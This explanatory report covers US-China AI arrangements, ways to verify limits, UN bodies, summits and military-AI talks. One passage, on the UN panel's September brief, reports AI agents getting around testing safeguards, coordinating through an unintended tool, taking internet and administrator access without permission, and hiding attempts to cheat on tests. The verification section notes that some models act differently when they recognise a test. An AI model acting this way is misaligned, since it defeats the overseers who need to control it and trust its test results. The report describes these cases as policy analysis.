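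6. **The Chinese side replies.** Its staff compare the addresses with the hospital's records, block them, and say whether anything is still happening. If the agent had reached nuclear command systems or something similarly critical, the message should go quickly to both leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. The message is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes details that let the victim shut the intruder out, because a deliberate attacker would lose its access by sending them. Even then, the warning could be cover for a second operation. A record of accurate messages about small incidents would help, which is another argument for a low threshold.

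Triolo also said the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If a government used an incident report to attack the weakness it revealed, the other side would probably not send another.

Downloaded models leave a bigger gap. The case above assumes that a company runs the agent on machines it controls and can switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what downloaded copies do and can't switch them off. This particularly affects China because so many of its leading models are open. Frudd reports that Bessent blames Chinese models for any AI-based attacks, though Bessent gave no evidence in the interview. If a Chinese model did attack an American company, Beijing might not know. Washington's idea in May of keeping models from non-state actors was aimed at that problem, but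 neither government has explained how it would work once the weights are public.

### What would a stronger agreement need?

A stronger agreement would set a limit that both sides could measure, such as a maximum amount of computing for a training run or a ban on releasing models that pass certain tests of hacking skill. It would need verification and an agreed response to breaches. Each government would also need the legal power to make its own companies comply, which Washington largely lacks today.

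Proposals for verification mostly involve counting chips, inspecting data centers or testing models.

**Counting chips** starts at the factory. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a register could record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a country declares 4 million chips and has secretly moved 1% of them, an inspector who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The required sample is about the same however many chips there are.

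A register shows the most computing a country could do with the chips it has declared, but not what those chips are doing. It also misses undeclared chips. The uncertainty alone in Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China amounts to enough chips for thirteen hidden clusters of 100,000 H100s each. A register also needs a rule for whether chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count toward the host country's total or China's.

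**Inspecting data centers** would come closer to monitoring how the chips are used. Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, including its servers and cooling, and satellites can spot the substations and cooling equipment. On the ground, inspectors could check the hardware against the register. But the chips look much the same whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions, and a developer could spread one training run over several smaller sites.

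The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in 2023. A chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the run and check that the results matched the snapshots. If they worked in a place both sides trusted, they could check how large the run was without giving the other country the model. The method would not cover chips that lacked the software or whose owners had tampered with it. Each government would also have to let software that the other had helped to design run on its most valuable machines, and trust it.

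**Testing models** directly examines the abilities that governments fear. Each country's testers could question the other's finished models without seeing their weights, and find out whether a model can, for example, break into a realistic network. A positive result is strong evidence, but a negative one is weaker because better instructions or further training might bring out an ability that the test missed, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Testers also learn nothing about models that the developer doesn't show them. The tests can be sensitive too, since a good test of bioweapons knowledge could be used to work out which knowledge matters for making such weapons.

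These methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If the chip register is nearly complete, a secret model has to be trained in a declared data center, where inspectors have some chance of noticing it. Verification also doesn't have to catch every breach to deter cheating. But computing limits become less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer chips, so somebody would have to revise the limits regularly.

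Both countries would have to accept inspectors, but most inspections would take place in the United States, in buildings owned by private companies. In return, American officials would see inside a Chinese industry they now estimate from customs records and leaks. Washington's new rule on remote access will give it some of this information anyway. Beijing gets nothing comparable about American developers, so it has some reason to want a mutual arrangement. Beijing would also have more hidden chips to explain.

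An exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expects from the dialogue, is much less than this. The two sides would compare methods, but each would still test its own models. The exchange would be useful groundwork, because the two countries can't agree on what level of hacking skill is dangerous until they measure it in roughly the same way.

### Is an enforceable agreement politically impossible?

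Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that enforceable agreements are currently "politically untenable" for both countries. The United States has most of the largest AI companies, and Chatham House sees no incentive for it to restrain them by international agreement when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Competition has stalled talks on global governance, and a durable system may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than coordination.

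The think tank also points to weaknesses that would remain even if relations improved. Companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and governments often lack the computers, experts and legal authority to examine the models. Countries also disagree about basic facts, so they would argue about whether a breach had occurred.

Chatham House has been right so far on its narrow claim. Its analysis appears to predate the September summit, so what has happened since is a reasonable test of it. Nothing the two governments have announced is enforceable. They have offered no inspections or penalties, and Stan points out that the White House's fact sheet does not even define an incident. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

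The article was too pessimistic about cooperation short of enforcement. It describes the race as preventing new forums on shared risks from emerging, but the United States and China have since created one. The forum is small, has met at least once, and would not naturally lead to inspections. But it contradicts the idea that intense competition rules out any joint institution.

The reason Chatham House gives for American reluctance is also weaker than it looks. Washington can regulate OpenAI but not Moonshot. An American law would hold back a dangerous ability only until Chinese developers caught up, so an agreement would be the only peaceful way to restrain developers in both countries. The administration seems instead to be holding back for the reason Trump gives, that limits would be expensive and lose America its lead. That reason could weaken if incidents became expensive, or if a later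 president valued the lead less.

China would probably object to showing its model weights, and American companies would object just as strongly. But inspectors can do some kinds of verification without copying weights, such as counting chips or testing a finished model. Beijing might refuse those checks too, because a chip count could expose smuggling and show the Americans how well their export controls are working. There is no public evidence that anyone has asked Beijing to accept them.

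Events only partly support the idea that cooperation takes a crisis. When the presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue, Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from public release because of what hackers might do with it, but nothing resembling a global AI crisis had happened. The Hugging Face attack in July may have helped to produce the incident channel, which the two governments agreed on in September. Warnings and medium-sized accidents therefore seem to be enough for modest cooperation.

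A real catastrophe might lead to inspections, as Chatham House hopes, or it might end cooperation if each government blamed the other. A working channel would make the second outcome less likely, which is probably the best argument for finishing it now.

### Would a deal between two states grow into a wider one?

One reason to think a US-China agreement could grow to include other countries is that a rule both accept would cover most of the risk before anyone else joined. Two governments can also settle definitions faster than 193 can. If they agreed on what counts as an incident and what a warning should contain, other countries could adopt the same definitions and format. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with an interest shared by two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union.

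Other countries already need such a channel. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. Australia, a close American ally, can telephone Washington, but a country on worse terms with Washington or Beijing would have more trouble getting an answer. Washington and Beijing would give up little by extending an incident channel to other countries, because warning a country gives it no control over American or Chinese companies.

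The opposite case is that the two powers would settle matters between themselves and leave everyone else with the result. They would have less reason to work through slower bodies where other states have a vote. They could also choose rules that suit countries with leading models, such as keeping the strongest models from everyone else, and describe this as safety. Washington has been fairly direct that it does not want its deal with Beijing to become the core of anything larger. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said that the dialogue must not be allowed to "drift toward global governance," Stan reports, and Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

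Beijing takes the opposite position, at least publicly, by linking the dialogue to global governance. It has less reason than Washington to keep the arrangement exclusive, since it has less computing power and more support in the UN General Assembly. But China also gains standing from being the only country that the United States treats as an equal in AI, and it might be reluctant to share that status.

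Whether an agreement would spread beyond the two countries probably depends on what it covers. An incident channel could well spread, because AI agents will get into systems in many countries and nobody gains from confusion about who sent them. Limits on developing advanced AI, if they came at all, would probably stay between the two for some time, since inspections are easier to negotiate when only two governments have secrets to protect. A published definition of an incident would be an early sign that the channel could spread, because other states cannot adopt a threshold they have not seen. Neither government had published one by mid-November.

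For now, the arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a channel meant to last until 2030 will need staff and procedures that his successor finds worth keeping.

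## Can the United Nations and the summits keep rivals in one forum?

The other 191 members of the UN are not part of the US-China dialogue. They can join discussions of AI governance mainly through the UN and the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Both have brought American and Chinese officials into the same room, but neither has produced a rule on advanced AI that binds either country. The UN now has a scientific panel that works quickly and an annual meeting open to everyone. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and in September 2026 a group of 20 countries began asking for a stronger institution without waiting for the United States or China.

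### How the UN got a panel and a dialogue

In 2023 Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body on AI called for global governance of the technology, according to a United Nations timeline. The advisory body's final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Its members considered an international AI agency but decided not to propose one yet. They thought states might need a body with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

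Later that month world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. Governments needed another 11 months to agree on the details, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025.

Guterres picked the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel has two American and two Chinese members. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

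The Panel summarizes existing research in one report a year and publishes shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It covers only civilian AI, and its reports can inform policy but must not prescribe it. It cannot order companies to hand over data or to allow tests of their models, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers choose to reveal.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lasts up to two days a year. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. Two days leave very little time for discussion, since a three-minute speech from every UN member would take more than nine and a half hours in total, not counting any speeches by companies or researchers.

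In an interview for Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, called the Dialogue the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. Her Estonian colleague, Rein Tammsaar, pointed out that developers of frontier models are concentrated in the United States and China, which leaves other countries "with a lot of questions." Ressa wondered whether the member states would act.

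The Dialogue's co-chairs produce a summary, which does not commit anyone to anything. They have a slightly harder task at the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, where they are supposed to look for common positions among governments. These are for use in a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that starts that September.

### How states voted

Most UN decisions on AI governance have passed without a vote, which means that no government objected strongly enough to demand one.

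| Date | Decision | Result | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | – |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on AI skills and infrastructure | No vote | – |
| September 2024 | Setting aside a Russian amendment to the Pact for the Future, which contains the Compact | 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions | Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria |
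| August 2025 | Creating the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote | – |
| February 2026 | Appointing the Panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions (Tunisia, Ukraine) | United States, Paraguay |

In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's resolution. The Russian amendment was about keeping the UN out of countries' domestic affairs and had little to do with AI, but a long fight over it could have delayed the whole package.

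By February 2026 the United States was almost alone in opposing the Panel. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel's members, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and argued that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

That objection would apply better to a regulator than to 40 experts who are not allowed to recommend policy. But Washington may have been concerned about what the experts' work could lead to. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. A government that wants no global rules has some reason to oppose an official account of why the world might need them.

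The vote did not stop the Panel or remove the American experts. It also doesn't show that 117 governments would support anything stronger, because appointing advisers places no burden on them. Another 72 members did not take part in the vote.

### Should governments have a say in the science?

Governments tend to ignore experts they did not help choose or direct, but experts who answer to governments may tone down unwelcome findings. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, describes this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

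The UN's panels on climate and biodiversity divide the work between governments and scientists. Governments help to choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A government that has approved the summary finds it harder to dismiss the findings. But a full cycle takes six to seven years for climate and about three for biodiversity, and the climate summaries have become harder to approve as the subject has become more political.

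AI changes so fast that a report that took six years to produce would mostly describe models no longer in use. The AI Panel therefore reports every year, and governments do not approve its text.

Governments disagreed over the Panel's independence during the negotiations. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a greater role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments then left the Panel's rules of procedure open because they could not agree on detailed ones. For climate and biodiversity, an assembly of all member states decides such rules.

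Governments agreed more easily on keeping technology companies from influencing the Panel. Yet four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms, Oweke notes. Excluding all such people would have had a serious drawback, since companies hold most of the evidence on the newest models. Governments also wanted to limit the role of UN agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations, so the agencies provide only administrative support.

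Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so he may be more sympathetic than others to giving governments a role. Still, his concern about legitimacy seems sound. The Panel can publish an alarming finding without approval from Washington or Beijing, but neither has agreed in advance to take it seriously. Publishing without approval is probably the better compromise for a technology that changes every few months. Slower, approved reports would not have won over the United States either, since it objects to the UN having a role.

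### What the Panel reported, and what followed

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel also points out that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The report covers seven areas, from the science and the economy to security, human rights and child safety. That range is wide enough to interest every government, but it leaves less room for the dangers of advanced AI.

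The Panel's brief of 21 September was much narrower, examining how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. According to dpa-AFX, the experts found that the agents had got around testing safeguards and coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose. They had gained internet and administrator access without permission and hidden their attempts to cheat on the tests. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

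Bengio said researchers had long thought that a loss of control would require three conditions: a misaligned goal (one the developer did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The Panel sees this as a problem beyond the speed of AI development, because safeguards designed today may fail against agents that understand them and plan around them.

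METR, a research group that tests AI models, had published the figures for agents and messages in its own investigation in August, so the Panel did not discover the incident. But many governments have no staff who can judge a technical report from an American company or research group. The Panel's experts, who come from every region, can tell them whether such a report is credible. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Guterres asked experts at AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel.

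It is hard to credit either publication with changing what governments do, and no government is known to have changed a law because of the Panel's work. The preliminary report gave the Geneva meeting a common starting point, as intended. Twenty governments issued their appeal for a stronger institution on the day the September brief came out, so they must have prepared it beforehand. The UN Security Council met on AI two days later, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it. The appeal and the Council meeting were also responses to the incidents themselves, which had been in the news for weeks.

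### From Bletchley to Paris

The AI summits began as a small, specialized alternative to the UN. In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park. The resulting declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed it, which was the summit's biggest success.

| Summit and text | Signatories | US | China | EU | India |
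|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025: statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 at first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

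In Seoul the work became more practical. Ministers agreed to look for common thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds and to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not keep its risks below them. One of the sixteen was the Chinese company Zhipu AI, although China's government signed neither of the official texts.

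France and India co-hosted the Paris summit. According to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, the first 61 signatories of the summit's declaration called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, less concentrated markets and more attention to AI's energy use. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain, by contrast, complained that the text offered too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

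The Paris text contained little about safety, so safety was not the main reason that Washington did not sign it. The summits' subject had moved from catastrophic risks to nearly everything that governments want from AI. More countries could sign a broader text, but it also contained more for the Trump administration to reject.

The summits have no permanent staff, and each host chooses the subject, so a host can easily start something new or drop what the last one began. Governments have still not agreed on the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. One project from Bletchley has lasted, a scientific assessment of AI safety led by Bengio. He also helps to run the UN's scientific report, which should at least keep the two from contradicting each other. The summits moved on to New Delhi in February 2026.

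### The safety institutes change their name

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Their staff test models and develop testing methods. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes. In November 2024 ten members, including the European Commission but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.

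The word "safety" then fell out of favor. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new name describes a narrower purpose. The founders wanted a common understanding of risks and how to reduce them, while the renamed network focuses on measuring what models do. Much of the practical work is the same, since members had already begun testing models together to find out why their results differed. The change probably made it easier for Washington to stay, because accurate measurement helps a government whether or not it wants to regulate AI.

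This is a fairly good outcome for such a small body, since any later limit on dangerous abilities would depend on consistent tests. But the network leaves out China. Bessent expects American and Chinese officials to exchange testing practices, but they would do so through their own dialogue, which might not use the network's methods.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The full text is less than a page long and makes three demands.

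1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release. Qualified independent evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organizations** should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Countries in all regions should have access to scientific expertise and to evaluation they can trust.
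3. **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call's wording is cautious in places. A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories don't commit to passing such laws. They ask other states only to explore the idea of the institution. As the Hindustan Times (2026) points out, the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody.

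Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). An institution that "enables" verification could do much less than that agency's inspectors do. For example, it might only publish test methods or train inspectors who work for national governments.

The power to convene states is the most original part, and it might be useful even without inspections. Suppose independent evaluators find in March that a new American model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. If Chinese developers are about six months behind, a model with the same ability could be available for anyone to download by the autumn. An emergency meeting would give every country several months to repair its systems, though it could not stop the second model's release.

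For this to work, the evaluators would need access to the model, as in the first demand, and someone would have to report their findings to the institution, as in the second. States would also have to agree on a threshold in advance, which they have been unable to do since Seoul.

The 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. News reports disagree about the number of countries because 22 people signed, and dpa-AFX, for example, reports 22 countries.

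| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Other European countries and Türkiye | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Gulf | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Canada and Australia | Canada, Australia |

France did not sign the Call. The confusion may come from a related declaration that France organized later, in November, which cites the Call. Nineteen of the EU's 27 members did not sign for themselves, although von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign, and neither did anyone from Latin America. The Call is still open to new signatories.

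The Call has supporters in both the American grouping, Pax Silica, and the Chinese one, WAICO. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had signed the WAICO treaty two months earlier. Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE belong to Pax Silica, as does Kazakhstan. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI's risks cross borders and that safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

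AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to this approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, thinks politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

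He is right about the speed, and governments can enforce their own laws while negotiating new ones. But national enforcement depends on the governments with authority over the developers. A European fine can hurt an American company that sells in Europe but has far less effect on a Chinese company that gives its model away. Prosecutors also act only after the damage is done, while the Call is mostly about warnings and tests beforehand.

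### From the Call to Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron tried to turn the appeal into working arrangements. On 9 November he held a meeting, partly by video, with the leaders of eight other countries, including Britain and Japan. The US treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also took part. The resulting text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), goes further than the September appeal in one respect, because companies signed it too.

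The promises are fairly specific. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for testing advanced models, using the work of the renamed network of institutes. The tests will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. Non-sensitive results will go into a public collection in a standard format. Developers promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have a way to shut them down. Governments promise to give whistleblowers a confidential channel and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

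Only six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists ten companies and four civil society groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed. Google, Meta and xAI did not, although all three had joined the White House's voluntary accord in September. No Chinese company appears on the list. The United States, Britain and Japan took part in the meeting without signing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. It also notes that the French announcement includes no timetable or penalties.

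### What can they do without the United States and China?

Most signatories of the two calls can hire evaluators, collect incident reports in one format, and share both with countries that have neither. The two largest American developers of pure AI products have promised the signatories some access. The signatories can also learn from each other's incidents without waiting to see whether the US-China channel works.

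The signatories also have some leverage over companies. The Netherlands could alarm any chipmaker by threatening to delay machines from ASML, which is based there, though it would be very unlikely to do so against US wishes. Several signatories host large data centers, which have to obey local law whoever owns them. A host country could require the operator to report serious incidents or let inspectors in. If one country did this alone, developers might move their work elsewhere, so the signatories would have to adopt the same rule together.

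The United Nations and the summits cannot set limits on the most capable AI models. The United States and China account for more than four fifths of new AI computing power, so an inspection agency that included neither country would have no access to most of the sites that matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency could be useful without inspecting the superpowers' weapons, but in AI the leading developers are the source of the risk that the signatories want to control.

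The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines is a rough guide to what such a group can achieve. Norway and Canada helped lead the campaign for it. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the trade in mines still shrank and much of the world stopped using them. But landmines were cheap weapons of limited value, whereas many governments regard advanced AI as the source of their future wealth and power. The ban also weakened when members felt threatened. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the Call for Control, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the danger from Russia.

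Creating a new institution would be easier than making it effective. The General Assembly can set up a body by majority vote, although budget decisions need two thirds of those voting. But that body would have no right to enter any country's data centers. A separate treaty could grant that right, but only in the countries that ratified it. The Security Council could impose inspections on all countries, but the United States and China can each veto them.

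The 20 countries would need many more votes in the General Assembly, and a large share would have to come from developing countries, where China has more support than the United States. China could help create the institution, in line with its public backing for the UN, while making sure that "verification" meant very little. Refusing to give the institution any real powers would do China less harm than opposing it openly.

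Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, Libnanews reports. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its members could at least discuss a common format for reporting AI incidents. The United States has already asked the group not to govern AI, so a shared format is a more realistic goal than a new agency.

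## Where do rules on military AI stand?

Governments discuss military AI in separate forums, and most of their texts on civilian AI leave it out. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue cover only civilian uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defense.

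Agreement on civilian AI is easier if no defense ministry has to approve it. The EU also has a legal reason to exclude military AI, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states. And international humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war, requiring armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

Regulating military and civilian AI separately is awkward because armies and civilians can use the same models. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The EU's rules can apply to a bank's use of such a chatbot but not to an army's.

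### The autonomous weapons talks

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The December 2025 draft by their group of governmental experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has set the parameters of the target, for example by telling it to attack any tank in a certain valley. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

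The CCW works by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal that the other 127 support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules at the review conference of December 2021. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the smaller task of drawing up elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair says in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that it met for 30 days over three years and reached consensus on 4 September 2026.

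It reached consensus by weakening the text. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, IANS reports. They removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. In a working paper that August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had defended a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Brazil complained in September that the final text did not recognize this ban.

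The experts kept a common description of the weapons and a statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. Turkey said in the closing session that these words set no new legal standard and do not mean constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

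Early on Saturday 21 November, delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate leaves out the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it.

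This is a small step forward, because the group previously only had to list elements and now has to write an agreement. But in 2028 either Russia or the United States will be able to block a binding protocol as easily as in 2021.

### What the General Assembly votes show

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions on military AI have won very large majorities. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly. The figures for autonomous weapons come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* for 2023, the United Nations for 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) for 2025, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) for 2026. The figures for military AI in general come from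 the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and those for nuclear command come from the United Nations.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
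| November 2025 (committee) | Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 | The United States, Russia and three others |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Six states |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| October 2026 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

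The United States was not among the opponents in 2023 or 2024. Under Trump it has voted with Russia and North Korea.

These majorities overstate support for a binding treaty, since a state can vote for negotiations in New York and still resist binding rules in Geneva. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states called for new law at the November conference, but that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany, which are all developing AI weapons, argued for a non-binding agreement.

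In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine states that voted against it, so they must have abstained.

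### The REAIM summits lose both leading powers

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) as a voluntary alternative to treaty talks. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. RSIS counted 40 endorsements from the 85 states that attended. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes only three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, and omits India and Russia.

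Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign. RSIS notes that the declaration omits a proposal by the summits' expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It also leaves out a permanent dialogue, and no country has been named as the next host. Fear of legal obligations cannot be the only reason the two powers opted out, since the declaration was voluntary and left out the most difficult proposal.

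### What do Russia and India want?

Russia wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it can block decisions, and sees no need for new rules. Its delegate said in September 2026 that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI. He argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how humans control them. According to Antena 3, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the November conference, while the Americans looked for a compromise.

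The war in Ukraine gives Russia an obvious motive to resist new rules. Jamming can cut the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is valuable. But Ukraine also faces jamming, and Antena 3 lists it among the states that were open to a new protocol.

India has moved further than Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists India among the four military powers that repeatedly blocked negotiations. India voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the opponents in 2024 or 2026, and in September it asked the review conference to endorse the experts' text.

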